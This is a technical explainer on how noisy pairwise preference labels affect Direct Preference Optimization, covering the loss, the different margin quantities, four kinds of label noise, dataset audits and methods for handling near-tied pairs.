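# Kinds of noise in pairwise preference data, and how they affect Direct Preference Optimization

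## Preference pairs, the DPO update and its margins

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each comparison has a prompt and two responses, and a person or another model has marked one response as better. Training raises the probability of that response relative to the other. Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO spread quickly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. DPO treats every label as correct, although labels can be unreliable, and the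 effect of an unreliable label on the model depends on the details of the update.

### How a pair comes about

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (the "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (the "loser"). In the original procedure, a model already trained on example answers writes two responses to the same prompt, and a human rater picks one. Sometimes several raters vote and the majority decides. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that most datasets of the time either had a single rater or included only the aggregated verdict, so users could not tell a unanimous vote from a narrow one.

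Human raters have since become less common. According to Lambert, most of the popular preference datasets now contain a strong language model's judgments of other models' outputs. Some developers skip the comparison and label responses by their source. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, the chosen responses came from the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and the rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, built preference pairs for 24,248 programming prompts by matching a verified answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o with another model's answer that had failed at least one unit test.

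Whatever the route, DPO receives the same bare record $(x, y_w, y_l)$. It contains no degree of preference and no count of votes.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Learning from such records requires an assumption about how labels arise. DPO takes over the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. The model supposes that every response has a single number attached to it, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

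$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Its inverse, $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, converts a probability back to a reward difference. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another reward for the same prompt.

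In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) compare the reward to an Elo score, a rating used in chess. They treat each label as the toss of a biased coin that selects a given response with probability $p$. The randomness comes from which rater gets the question.

Bradley-Terry makes a strong assumption about how preferences fit together. If raters prefer A to B at odds of three to one, and B to C at three to one, then under the model they must prefer A to C at nine to one. The model also rules out cycles, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Real raters' preferences may not meet either condition.

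### From rewards to the DPO loss

RLHF estimates $r$ with a separate reward model. It then trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ (the model in training) to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen model that is usually identical to the policy at the start. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This optimisation problem has an exact solution, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) give in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*:

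$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward responses, and a small $\beta$ means a steep tilt.

DPO runs this equation backwards. Solving for the reward splits it into two terms. One is $\beta$ times the log-probability of the response under $\pi^*$ minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the other is $\beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. With the current policy in the place of $\pi^*$, the difference becomes

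$$s = \beta\,\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Every term in $s$ is a log-probability that a language model can compute for a given text. The probability of the recorded label is $\sigma(s)$, and the DPO loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(s)$. Training minimises the average loss over the dataset, without using a reward model or generating new text.

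The derivative of $-\log\sigma(s)$ with respect to $s$ is $-\sigma(-s)$. The reference model's terms drop out, because its parameters stay fixed, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta \; \sigma(-s)\, \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big]$$

An optimiser steps against the gradient, so the update follows the bracket, pushing the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so both probabilities can fall during training, with the rejected one falling further, as Lambert describes.

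The factor $\sigma(-s)$ is the update weight. It equals the probability that the policy, treated as a reward model, assigns to the opposite of the label. The weight is close to 1 when the policy has moved firmly against the label and close to 0 when it has moved firmly with it. The constant $\beta$ multiplies the whole expression and also appears in $s$. The code that accompanies *Direct Preference Optimization* defaults to $\beta = 0.1$, and all the worked examples here use that value.

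### Four quantities that share a name

Papers on DPO use the word "margin" for at least four different numbers. In an example pair, the chosen response has a log-probability of −120 under the reference model and the rejected response has −110. After some training, the policy gives them −118 and −113. An outside reward model scores them 8 and 6.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
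| Reference margin | $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$ | −120 − (−110) = −10 |
| Policy margin | $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ | −118 − (−113) = −5 |
| Implicit margin, $s$ | $\beta \times$ (policy margin − reference margin) | 0.1 × (−5 + 10) = 0.5 |
| Reward gap | outside score of $y_w$ − outside score of $y_l$ | 8 − 6 = 2 |

The reference margin is fixed for each pair, so developers can compute and store it for a whole dataset before training, which also saves memory during training. The policy margin and the implicit margin change with every update. The reward gap comes from an external scorer and doesn't depend on the policy or the reference model. Its scale depends on the scorer, so a gap of two points on one rater's ten-point scale need not equal a difference of 2 in Bradley-Terry rewards.

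A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Dividing each sum by the length of its response before subtracting gives a per-token margin, which can have the opposite sign to the summed margin. If the chosen response above has 100 tokens and the rejected one 80, the averages are −1.2 and −1.375, so the per-token reference margin is +0.175, while the summed margin is −10.

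Papers name these quantities inconsistently. Chen and colleagues and *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) call $s$ the "reward margin", which is easy to confuse with the reward gap. Cai and colleagues call it the "reference-relative preference margin". In *ROPO* (2024), which presents a training method for noisy preference data, "log-likelihood margin" means the policy margin. Chen and colleagues also put the rejected response in the numerator of their reference log-ratio, so it has the opposite sign to the reference margin. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) combines two of the quantities in one objective. The policy must favour the chosen response by an offset that depends on how much better that response is, so a reward gap sets a target for a margin inside the loss.

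Confusing the policy margin with the implicit margin is the most harmful mistake. In the example $s$ is positive, so by DPO's own measure the policy has learned the label. But the policy margin is −5, so the model remains about 150 times more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. For the two responses to be equally likely, $s$ would have to reach 1.0 and the loss would have to fall from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.31. With a reference margin of −50, $s$ would have to reach 5 and the loss would have to fall to 0.007. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the policy ranks a pair correctly only when the loss is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is the reference margin with its sign reversed.

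They also measured how often this happens by training three models with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and following 1,000 of the training pairs. For Pythia 2.8B, an open model, the loss fell steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly had changed order. A training log can therefore show a high share of pairs with positive $s$ (often called "reward accuracy") while the share with a positive policy margin ("ranking accuracy") hardly changes. The experiment covers one dataset and models that are now old and small, but the threshold follows from algebra and holds for any model.

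### Where the implicit margin should end up

Suppose that a great many raters compare the same two responses, A and B, and that a share $p$ of them prefers A. Count $s$ as positive when it favours A. The average loss over all these labels is

$$-p \log \sigma(s) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-s)$$

and its derivative with respect to $s$ is $\sigma(s) - p$. The minimum lies where $\sigma(s) = p$, that is, at $s = \text{logit}(p)$. An even split gives a best $s$ of 0, a share of 0.8 gives 1.39, and a share of 0.99 gives 4.60. If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, $\text{logit}(p)$ is exactly the difference between the true rewards, so with enough labels DPO would recover the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

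The best policy margin is the reference margin plus $\text{logit}(p)/\beta$. Chen and colleagues state the same result as a ratio of probabilities, with the reference model's ratio multiplied by $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$. For $p = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is $4^{10}$, or about a million. It applies to the probabilities of whole responses, so the equivalent shift of 13.9 in the margin, spread over 200 tokens, is only 0.07 per token. For the pair in the table, this shift would move the policy margin from −10 to +3.9.

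Real datasets seldom have many labels for one pair. With a single label, the second term of the average loss vanishes. The remaining term, $-\log\sigma(s)$, keeps falling as $s$ grows, so it has no minimum at any finite value. The formula gives the same result, since one vote out of one is an observed share of 1 and $\text{logit}(1)$ is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a true preference of 0.8 where the few available labels all favour the same response. The policy that minimises the loss then gives the other response zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty fails to keep the policy near the reference model. In presenting their formula, Chen and colleagues also warn that one rater's verdict does not mean all raters would agree, and that estimating $p$ takes more samples.

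In practice, margins stay finite because developers stop training after a few passes over the data. The pairs also share one set of parameters, so opposing labels on similar pairs partly average out. Single labels can produce a margin of roughly $\text{logit}(p)$ only through this averaging, which depends on the model treating the pairs as similar. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that RLHF has a safeguard that DPO lacks. In practice, its reward model never fits the infinite rewards that unanimous labels imply, and this underfitting keeps the final policy closer to the reference.

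### The first step and the steps after it

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical. The policy margin of every pair therefore equals its reference margin, so $s = 0$, the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and the update weight is $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. Every pair gets this weight, whether its reference margin is −50 or +50, its reward gap is enormous or zero, and its label is correct or incorrect. The gradients still differ from pair to pair in direction and size because the responses differ.

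Lambert remarks that DPO treats every pair with equal weight. This is true of the loss, which is a plain average, but it is true of the gradient only at this starting point. As soon as the parameters move, the implicit margins spread out and the weights follow:

| Implicit margin $s$ | Policy margin compared with reference margin | Loss | Update weight $\sigma(-s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 20 lower | 2.13 | 0.88 |
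| 0 | equal | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 20 higher | 0.13 | 0.12 |

A small step on one pair alone always raises that pair's $s$. But $s$ can become negative because the other pairs change the same parameters. If most of the data pushes the policy one way, a pair whose label points the other way has its margin reduced. Its weight then rises from 0.50 towards 1, while the weights of pairs that fit the general trend fall towards 0. At $s = -2$, a pair has more than seven times the weight of a pair at $s = 2$. The longer training runs, the larger the share of each update that comes from pairs the policy has moved against.

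The weight depends on how far the policy's margin has moved from the reference model's. If a pair starts with a reference margin of +30 and its policy margin drops to +10, then $s = -2$ and the weight is 0.88, although the policy still strongly favours the chosen response. The pair with log-probabilities of −118 and −113 has a weight of only 0.38, although the policy still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response. The weight also doesn't depend on why a pair's margin has fallen below the reference margin. A correct label that is hard to learn and a wrong label can both have $s = -2$, and both then get a weight of 0.88.

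## Four ways a preference label can be unreliable, and how common they are

Suppose somebody asks a language model how long to boil an egg. One response advises six minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a firm one, and the other advises forty minutes. Nearly every rater would choose the first response, so a label favouring it is about as reliable as a preference label can be. Small changes to this pair produce four kinds of unreliable label.

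An example of small-margin ambiguity is a pair in which one response paraphrases the other. The two are equally useful, so a rater who has to pick one has no basis for choosing, and the label is close to random.

If instead one response gives only the six-minute time and the other only the ten-minute time, people who like a runny yolk prefer six minutes, while a parent cooking for a small child may want ten. Each has a firm preference, but the prompt doesn't record who is asking. This is called context-sensitive instability, a term that also covers preferences that shift with something that shouldn't matter, such as which response appears first on the screen.

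A label is sign-flipped when the chosen and rejected responses are recorded the wrong way round. For example, if the rater clicks the wrong button on the original pair, the forty-minute egg response is recorded as chosen.

Length bias occurs when raters favor a response because it is longer. Suppose one response gives good advice briefly, and another buries the same advice in four paragraphs of tangents. A rater in a hurry assumes the longer response is more thorough and picks it. If raters do this regularly, some labels will reflect length instead of quality.

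Researchers have no agreed classification of preference noise. These four kinds are a working division, which is useful because the kinds need different remedies.

### Three tests

The four kinds of unreliability differ in whether a right answer exists, whether the error is random or systematic, and whether collecting more labels would fix it.

| Kind | Is there a right answer? | Random or systematic? | Would more labels cure it? |
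|---|---|---|---|
| Small-margin ambiguity | Barely | Random | Yes, by revealing a near-even split |
| Context-sensitive instability | One for each context | Systematic within a context, seemingly random across contexts | No, unless the record includes the context |
| Sign-flipped label | Yes | Usually random | Yes, by majority vote |
| Length bias | Yes | Systematic | No |

Collecting several labels per pair corrects misclicks well but helps much less with close pairs. If raters misclick on 5% of pairs, a majority vote among three raters reduces the share of wrong labels to 0.7%. But if 55% of raters prefer A, three votes produce a majority for A only 57% of the time, and it takes nearly 400 votes to distinguish a 55% share from an even split with the usual 95% confidence. Knowing which response wins such a close vote matters little for DPO, because the best implicit margin for a 55% share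 is only 0.20. A few dozen votes are enough to show that the split is far from 90 to 10.

With length bias, extra votes make matters worse. If 70% of raters prefer the padded egg recipe because it is longer, its share of a thousand votes will be very close to 70%, and the best implicit margin becomes 0.85 in favour of the worse response.

When raters disagree about whether egg yolks should be runny or firm, extra votes measure how many prefer them runny, but the majority's choice can't suit both groups. Stating the eater's taste in the prompt would replace the disputed pair with two pairs that each have a clear answer. Order effects are easier to handle, because they average out over many labels if raters see the responses in random order.

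The table has exceptions. For example, if a script swaps two columns of a dataset by mistake, the resulting sign-flipped labels are entirely systematic, so collecting more labels through the same script wouldn't help.

### Other classifications

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) distinguish pointwise from pairwise noise in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, which introduced Dr. DPO, a noise-resistant variant of DPO. Pointwise noise is a defect in a single response, such as a film review full of meaningless chatter. Pairwise noise is a wrong ranking, in which the worse of two reviews is labelled as better. Pairwise noise corresponds to sign-flipped labels, and the researchers simulate it by swapping the responses in randomly selected pairs. Pointwise noise falls outside the four kinds, because a pair of rambling reviews can still have a correct label. In their experiments, it enters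 only through the fine-tuning before DPO, where it makes the reference model worse but does not change the preference pairs.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in the first version of *wDPO*, separate "hard noise", meaning reversed labels, from ambiguous comparisons between nearly indistinguishable responses. In the safety dataset they use as an illustration, reversed pairs have negative reward gaps, and a large share of all pairs has gaps near zero. Their training method treats the two groups differently, but it has no category for length bias. If the reward model that computes the gaps also favours long responses, a label decided by length will have a clearly positive gap and look reliable.

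The DPO survey by Liu and colleagues has the closest match to these four kinds, grouping data quality problems into heterogeneity, distinguishability and noise. Heterogeneity means that raters differ, so a model trained on pooled labels follows the majority and neglects minority views. Distinguishability is the size of the difference between the responses, and noise covers errors and inconsistencies. Heterogeneity is narrower than context-sensitive instability because it concerns only who does the rating, whereas a detail missing from the prompt can change the same person's verdict. The survey covers length bias separately, as a property of the trained model, and length can distort the DPO update as well as the label.

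*Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mistakes, which come from inattention or misunderstanding, from legitimate disagreement among people with different views. It treats both as noise because, it argues, they are indistinguishable to an algorithm that fits a single shared preference. In the egg example, if most raters like a runny yolk, this approach treats the preferences of those who like a firm yolk as noise.

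### How the kinds overlap

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label has a 45% chance of marking the worse response as preferred when the two rewards differ by 0.2, and a 2% chance when they differ by 4. Wrong labels are therefore more common on close pairs, even when annotators make no mistakes. Calling these labels sign-flipped would be misleading, because the two responses differ so little in reward.

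Evidence from grammar correction fits this pattern. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), language models voted on pairs of candidate corrections, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which all three votes agreed. Four people then judged 50 of the kept pairs and 50 on which the models had split two to one. The people reached a consensus on 62% of the unanimous pairs and 38% of the split ones. When they did, the models' label matched theirs in 77.4% of the unanimous cases and 57.9% of the split ones. This last comparison uses only 31 and 19 pairs, too few to rule out chance, but larger data show a similar pattern. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared verdicts by OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of people. Agreement rose from 70% when the two competing models were similarly strong to nearly 100% when one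 was much stronger.

A split vote can mean either that every rater was indifferent or that half were sure of one response and half were sure of the other. To measure splits, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses four datasets with at least two annotators for every response, some of which are reward models with different training objectives. In one dataset, three to five people rated each pair. Three votes measure a split poorly, because three raters who each toss a coin will all agree a quarter of the time.

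Length bias can also produce a wrong label. A single label can't show whether the rater fell for padding or clicked the wrong button. Only a pattern over many pairs can distinguish the two, since misclicks favour neither long nor short responses. The pattern varies between datasets. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict which response raters preferred. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (HH-RLHF) and on a dataset called UltraFeedback, the probe's errors concentrated on pairs of similar length. The paper attributes this to preferences being most subjective on those pairs, but length may also make the preferred response easy to predict on the remaining pairs. On Nectar, another preference dataset, the errors instead fell on pairs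 with differing lengths.

### Where "20 to 40%" comes from

Papers on noisy preferences often state that 20 to 40% of pairs are noisy. Cao and colleagues cite *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) for this figure. Its authors, Gao, Alon and Metzler, compiled the range from earlier papers. They define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's verdict. Their only figure for human raters, which they attribute to Zheng and colleagues, is that 19 to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are noisy.

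The numbers match a different quantity in that source, the rate at which two people disagreed. Zheng and colleagues asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to judge answers by six models to 80 questions. They regarded these people as experts, more skilled than average crowd workers. Two randomly chosen people gave the same verdict on the same question 63% of the time when a tie counted as a verdict, and 81% of the time among votes without ties, which leaves disagreement rates of 37% and 19%. Gao and colleagues don't show the calculation, but the match is exact. Their range for AI raters on the same questions, 15–34%, likewise equals 100% minus the 85% and 66% agreement between GPT-4 and people. The other entries, for AI raters and reward models on other tasks, run from about 21% to 41%.

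At least the human part of "20 to 40%" is therefore a rate of disagreement between raters, which is a poor guide to the error rate. If two raters each err independently with probability $e$, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability $2e(1-e)$. A disagreement rate of 19% then corresponds to an error rate of only about 11% per label. This calculation still counts every disagreement as an error, although raters can disagree on close or context-dependent pairs without either being wrong. Disagreement also misses errors that raters share, such as when both wrongly prefer a padded response. The true error rate could therefore be lower or higher than the disagreement rate. The 37% figure is even less suitable, because it counts "tie" against "A is better" as a disagreement, and DPO's records contain no ties.

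Zheng and colleagues also collected some evidence on how much disagreement is error. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their choice in only 34%. Some of the people willing to change may have deferred to a confident explanation. The majority who kept their choice probably really disagreed with GPT-4.

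A judge's self-contradictions are easier to interpret because they measure context-sensitive instability directly, without a ground truth. On a test of position bias in the same study, GPT-4 gave the same verdict with the responses in either order on 65% of pairs, and on 77.5% after seeing three examples of good judgments. Those figures describe a model from 2023.

### An early experiment with injected noise

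Gao and colleagues also measured how noise affects DPO. This requires knowing the correct labels, so they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and used its scores as the ground truth. A 770-million-parameter model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these into pairs. They did this for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant.

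They then corrupted the labels at rates from 5% to 50%, using one of three methods at a time:

- flipping each label with a fixed probability, whatever the responses;
- drawing each label from the Bradley-Terry probability, with a temperature that sets the amount of noise;
- adding Gaussian noise to both scores before comparing them.

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored the DPO-trained model's response above the starting model's.

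At noise rates below 30%, ten extra points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30. The paper's abstract mentions only that ten extra points can lower the win rate by 30, and Cao and colleagues repeat this without adding that it holds only at the highest noise rates, where the labels are already close to random. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, but fewer than half at 50%.

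The three methods of corrupting labels did about the same harm at the same noise rate. This is a little surprising, because flipping labels with a fixed probability also affects pairs with a wide reward gap, while the other two methods mostly affect pairs with a narrow one. The win rate may hide a difference, because it counts narrow and wide wins equally.

The kind of noise did affect how well filtering worked. The researchers dropped pairs whose two reward-model scores were close, which improved the results under Bradley-Terry and Gaussian noise, even at a setting that discarded more than half of the data. Filtering didn't help with flips that had a fixed probability, because these are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. The filter also used the same scores that defined the right answers, which developers don't have in practice. None of the three methods simulates length bias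 or missing context, so the finding that only the rate of noise matters doesn't extend to systematic errors. The models are also tiny by current standards.

### Audits of open datasets

More recently, *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to score both responses of every pair in five open DPO datasets. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the rejected response scored higher in 20 to 30% of pairs. This was rarer in the fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, whose creators made the rejected responses by planting bugs in code. A second reward model led to similar conclusions. However, TuluDPO overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback, so the datasets aren't independent.

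A reward model that is wrong on 20% of pairs will contradict 20% of the labels in a dataset even if every label is correct. If 10% of the labels are wrong, and the reward model's mistakes are independent of them, it will contradict 26%. A contradiction rate between 20 and 30% is therefore compatible with very few wrong labels, although Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the chosen response often isn't the better one. The rate also doesn't distinguish between the four kinds of noise.

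GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback and sometimes gave both responses in a pair the same score, which made the choice between them arbitrary. In HelpSteer2, the reward gap between the two responses is near zero for most pairs. Djuhera and colleagues formed these pairs from the mean of human ratings, which cover verbosity as well as helpfulness and correctness. If the mean includes verbosity, a response can be preferred for being wordier.

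Training results suggest that some of the contradicted pairs do harm. The researchers built a new mixture, UltraMix, from pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label, and also filtered by prompt quality and task type. It has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 56.0 over 14 benchmarks after training on UltraMix, compared with 54.0 after training on TuluDPO. The other changes to the mixture may explain part of this gain, however, and the researchers found that filtering on reward alone wasn't enough.

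Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched for records that conflict with their neighbours. They put a similar record into the prompt as an example, measured how much this changed a model's probability for the original record, and flagged the outliers. They flagged 344 of the 8,433 HelpSteer2 responses with the top rating, then looked for very low-rated responses that were similar and answered similar prompts, which gave 70 pairs. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the same flaw in both responses in 18 of these pairs (26%), compared with 4 of 70 comparable pairs without a flag (6%). Neither share is an error rate for the whole dataset, because both samples consist of pairs whose ratings conflict.

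The flaws included invented citations and wrong calendar dates. Song and colleagues suggest that raters favour fluent, well-formatted text even when it is false. If so, the error is systematic, like length bias, and a second or third rater would probably repeat it.

Song and colleagues compared the AI judge's findings on the test portion of HH-RLHF with the preferences of other language models. These models also disagreed with the human label in 73 to 83% of the cases where the judge had found an error, and in 87 to 95% when judges from three model families were unanimous. This agreement makes it less likely that the findings reflect a quirk of one judge, although models with similar training may share the same biases. Repairing or removing the flagged training records and running DPO again raised reward accuracy by 0.5 to 0.6 points overall.

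## Pairs of nearly equal quality

A preference pair doesn't record how strong the preference was, so DPO applies the same loss to a narrow win as to a clear one. This matters most when the two responses are nearly equal in quality, because the model should then change very little.

If 55% of raters would prefer response A to response B, the best implicit margin $s$ is 0.20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy margin should then move about 2 nats (units of natural-log probability) towards A, which multiplies A's odds against B by about seven. But the dataset usually holds only one label for the pair, and the loss on a single label has no finite optimum. If the label favours A, training pushes $s$ up past 0.20. In the other 45% of cases, the label favours B and training pushes $s$ down.

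Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs like this one, with one label each. About 550 labels favor the slightly better response, and the other 450 favor the slightly worse one. At the first step, each label pulls its pair's $s$ up or down with a strength of 0.5. If the model treats the pairs as alike, 900 of these pulls cancel out, leaving an average pull of 0.05 in the right direction. This average pull shrinks to zero as $s$ reaches 0.20. If the model instead has the capacity and training time to fit each pair separately, it learns 450 preferences backwards and exaggerates the other 550. If a pair learned backwards ends at $s = -3$, its policy margin is 32 nats away from where it should be.

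The averaging is also slow. For these pairs, the standard deviation of a single label's pull is ten times the average pull, so finding the right direction takes hundreds of labels on similar pairs, just as it takes hundreds of votes on one pair. A handful of labels is enough when 90% of raters agree.

### Why developers drop close pairs

Many developers remove pairs of nearly equal quality before training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. The Llama 3 team discarded pairs with similar responses, and the Qwen2 team paired only the responses that its reward model ranked highest and lowest.

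Experiments with plain DPO mostly support this practice. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each. The wider the gap, the better the trained model did on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Training on close pairs also reduced the loss more slowly and produced smaller implicit margins. The groups were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the result, but the quality of the responses might, since a pair can have a wide gap only if its chosen response scores well and its rejected response scores badly.

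Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of adding close pairs to clear ones. They sampled 32 translations of each source sentence from BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual language model, and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a close pair, with the higher-scoring one labelled as chosen. For Chinese to English, they had about 16,000 pairs of each kind. DPO on both kinds did worse than DPO on the clear pairs alone at nearly every distance from the reference model. The same happened for French to English, and for summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia 2.8B.

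Some of the harm may come from likelihood displacement, DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of both responses at once. Pang and colleagues suggest that this is common when the responses are hard to tell apart. If two responses share most of their wording, an update that makes one less likely will tend to make the other less likely too. This explanation applies to responses with similar wording, but equally good responses can have hardly a word in common, as with two translations or two replies to a request for advice.

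### The near-synonym test

In the most extreme test, Mohri and Zhong (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) made 100 synthetic pairs whose responses had the same meaning and differed by only a few characters, then trained Llama 3 8B on them five times. With DPO, the loss stalled at 0.17, at an implicit margin of about 1.70. Their method, SA-DPO, which uses a target margin that shrinks as the responses become more similar in meaning, reached a loss of 0.003. They conclude that DPO is unstable on near-synonyms because it forces the model to "hallucinate" a preference, and that SA-DPO avoids this.

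The numbers don't support the second half of that conclusion. If two responses are interchangeable, the implicit margin should be 0 and the loss should be 0.69. The DPO-trained model's margin of 1.70 means that it gives 85% probability to a label that is no better than a coin toss, so it has indeed acquired a preference it shouldn't have. But SA-DPO's margin was 6.32, which corresponds to 99.8%, an even stronger preference. A very low training loss on pairs like these indicates that the model has fitted arbitrary labels.

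Mohri and Zhong also prove that a low DPO loss need not mean a low rate of misranked pairs. Their proof uses a pair whose preference is certain, but to which every model under consideration gives nearly equal scores. A model that gives exactly equal scores then has almost the lowest loss any of these models can reach, yet it counts as misranking the pair. This is a gap in the theory, but it has little bearing on true near-ties. If the responses' rewards were nearly equal, the preference wouldn't be certain, and misranking them would do almost no harm.

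### The information in a close label

There is also a statistical argument for keeping close pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, let $y = 1$ if the rater picks A and $y = 0$ otherwise, and let $p = \sigma(s)$ be the chance of picking A. The derivative of the label's log-probability with respect to $s$ is $y - p$. The variance of this derivative is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity:

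$$I(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big] = p(1-p)$$

The information per label is 0.25 at an even split, 0.248 at $p = 0.55$, 0.16 at $p = 0.8$ and 0.02 at $p = 0.98$. With $n$ labels, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. Measuring the difference equally well takes about 13 times as many labels at $p = 0.98$ as at an even split, because a label that is easy to predict adds very little information.

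It takes few labels to learn that the reward difference between two replies is close to zero, but hundreds to learn which reply is better. Knowing that the difference is small is still useful. If raters split evenly between formal and informal replies, their labels show that formality adds little reward, and a model trained on them is less likely to drift towards either style.

The argument depends on the Bradley-Terry model being correct, and small departures from the model do the most harm when pairs are close. Suppose the true reward difference is 0.20 in A's favour, but raters have a slight bias towards some feature of B that adds 0.30 to B's apparent reward. The share preferring A drops from 55% to 47.5%, so the majority picks the worse response. With a true difference of 4, the same bias lowers the share only from 98.2% to 97.6%.

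The formula also measures information about $s$, but training changes the model's parameters, so a pair's contribution to learning also depends on how much $s$ changes when the parameters change. For two nearly identical texts, the gradients of the two log-probabilities mostly cancel, so the pair contributes little even at $p = 0.5$. The argument is therefore better suited to responses that differ visibly but are equally good.

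The translation experiment gives some evidence that omitting such pairs has a drawback. Chen, Yang and colleagues computed implicit margins for pairs that the models hadn't seen in training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs an average margin of only 0.7, but the standard deviation was 13.2, so the margins almost always implied near certainty that one of two equally good translations was better. Adding tied pairs to the training data cut the standard deviation to 4.8. It also kept the policy closer to the reference model, as the theory predicts, since the best $s$ for an even split is 0. DPO with tied pairs produced worse translations but better-calibrated margins.

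### MixDPO

Pang and colleagues looked for another use for close pairs. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the data from the widest rating gap to the narrowest and trains with DPO until the gap falls below a threshold. It then switches to supervised fine-tuning, which simply trains the model to reproduce the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(s) & \text{if the rating gap is at least } \tau \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

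Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response. On UltraFeedback, a threshold of 0.5 sends 7,387 pairs to supervised fine-tuning, about 12% of the dataset.

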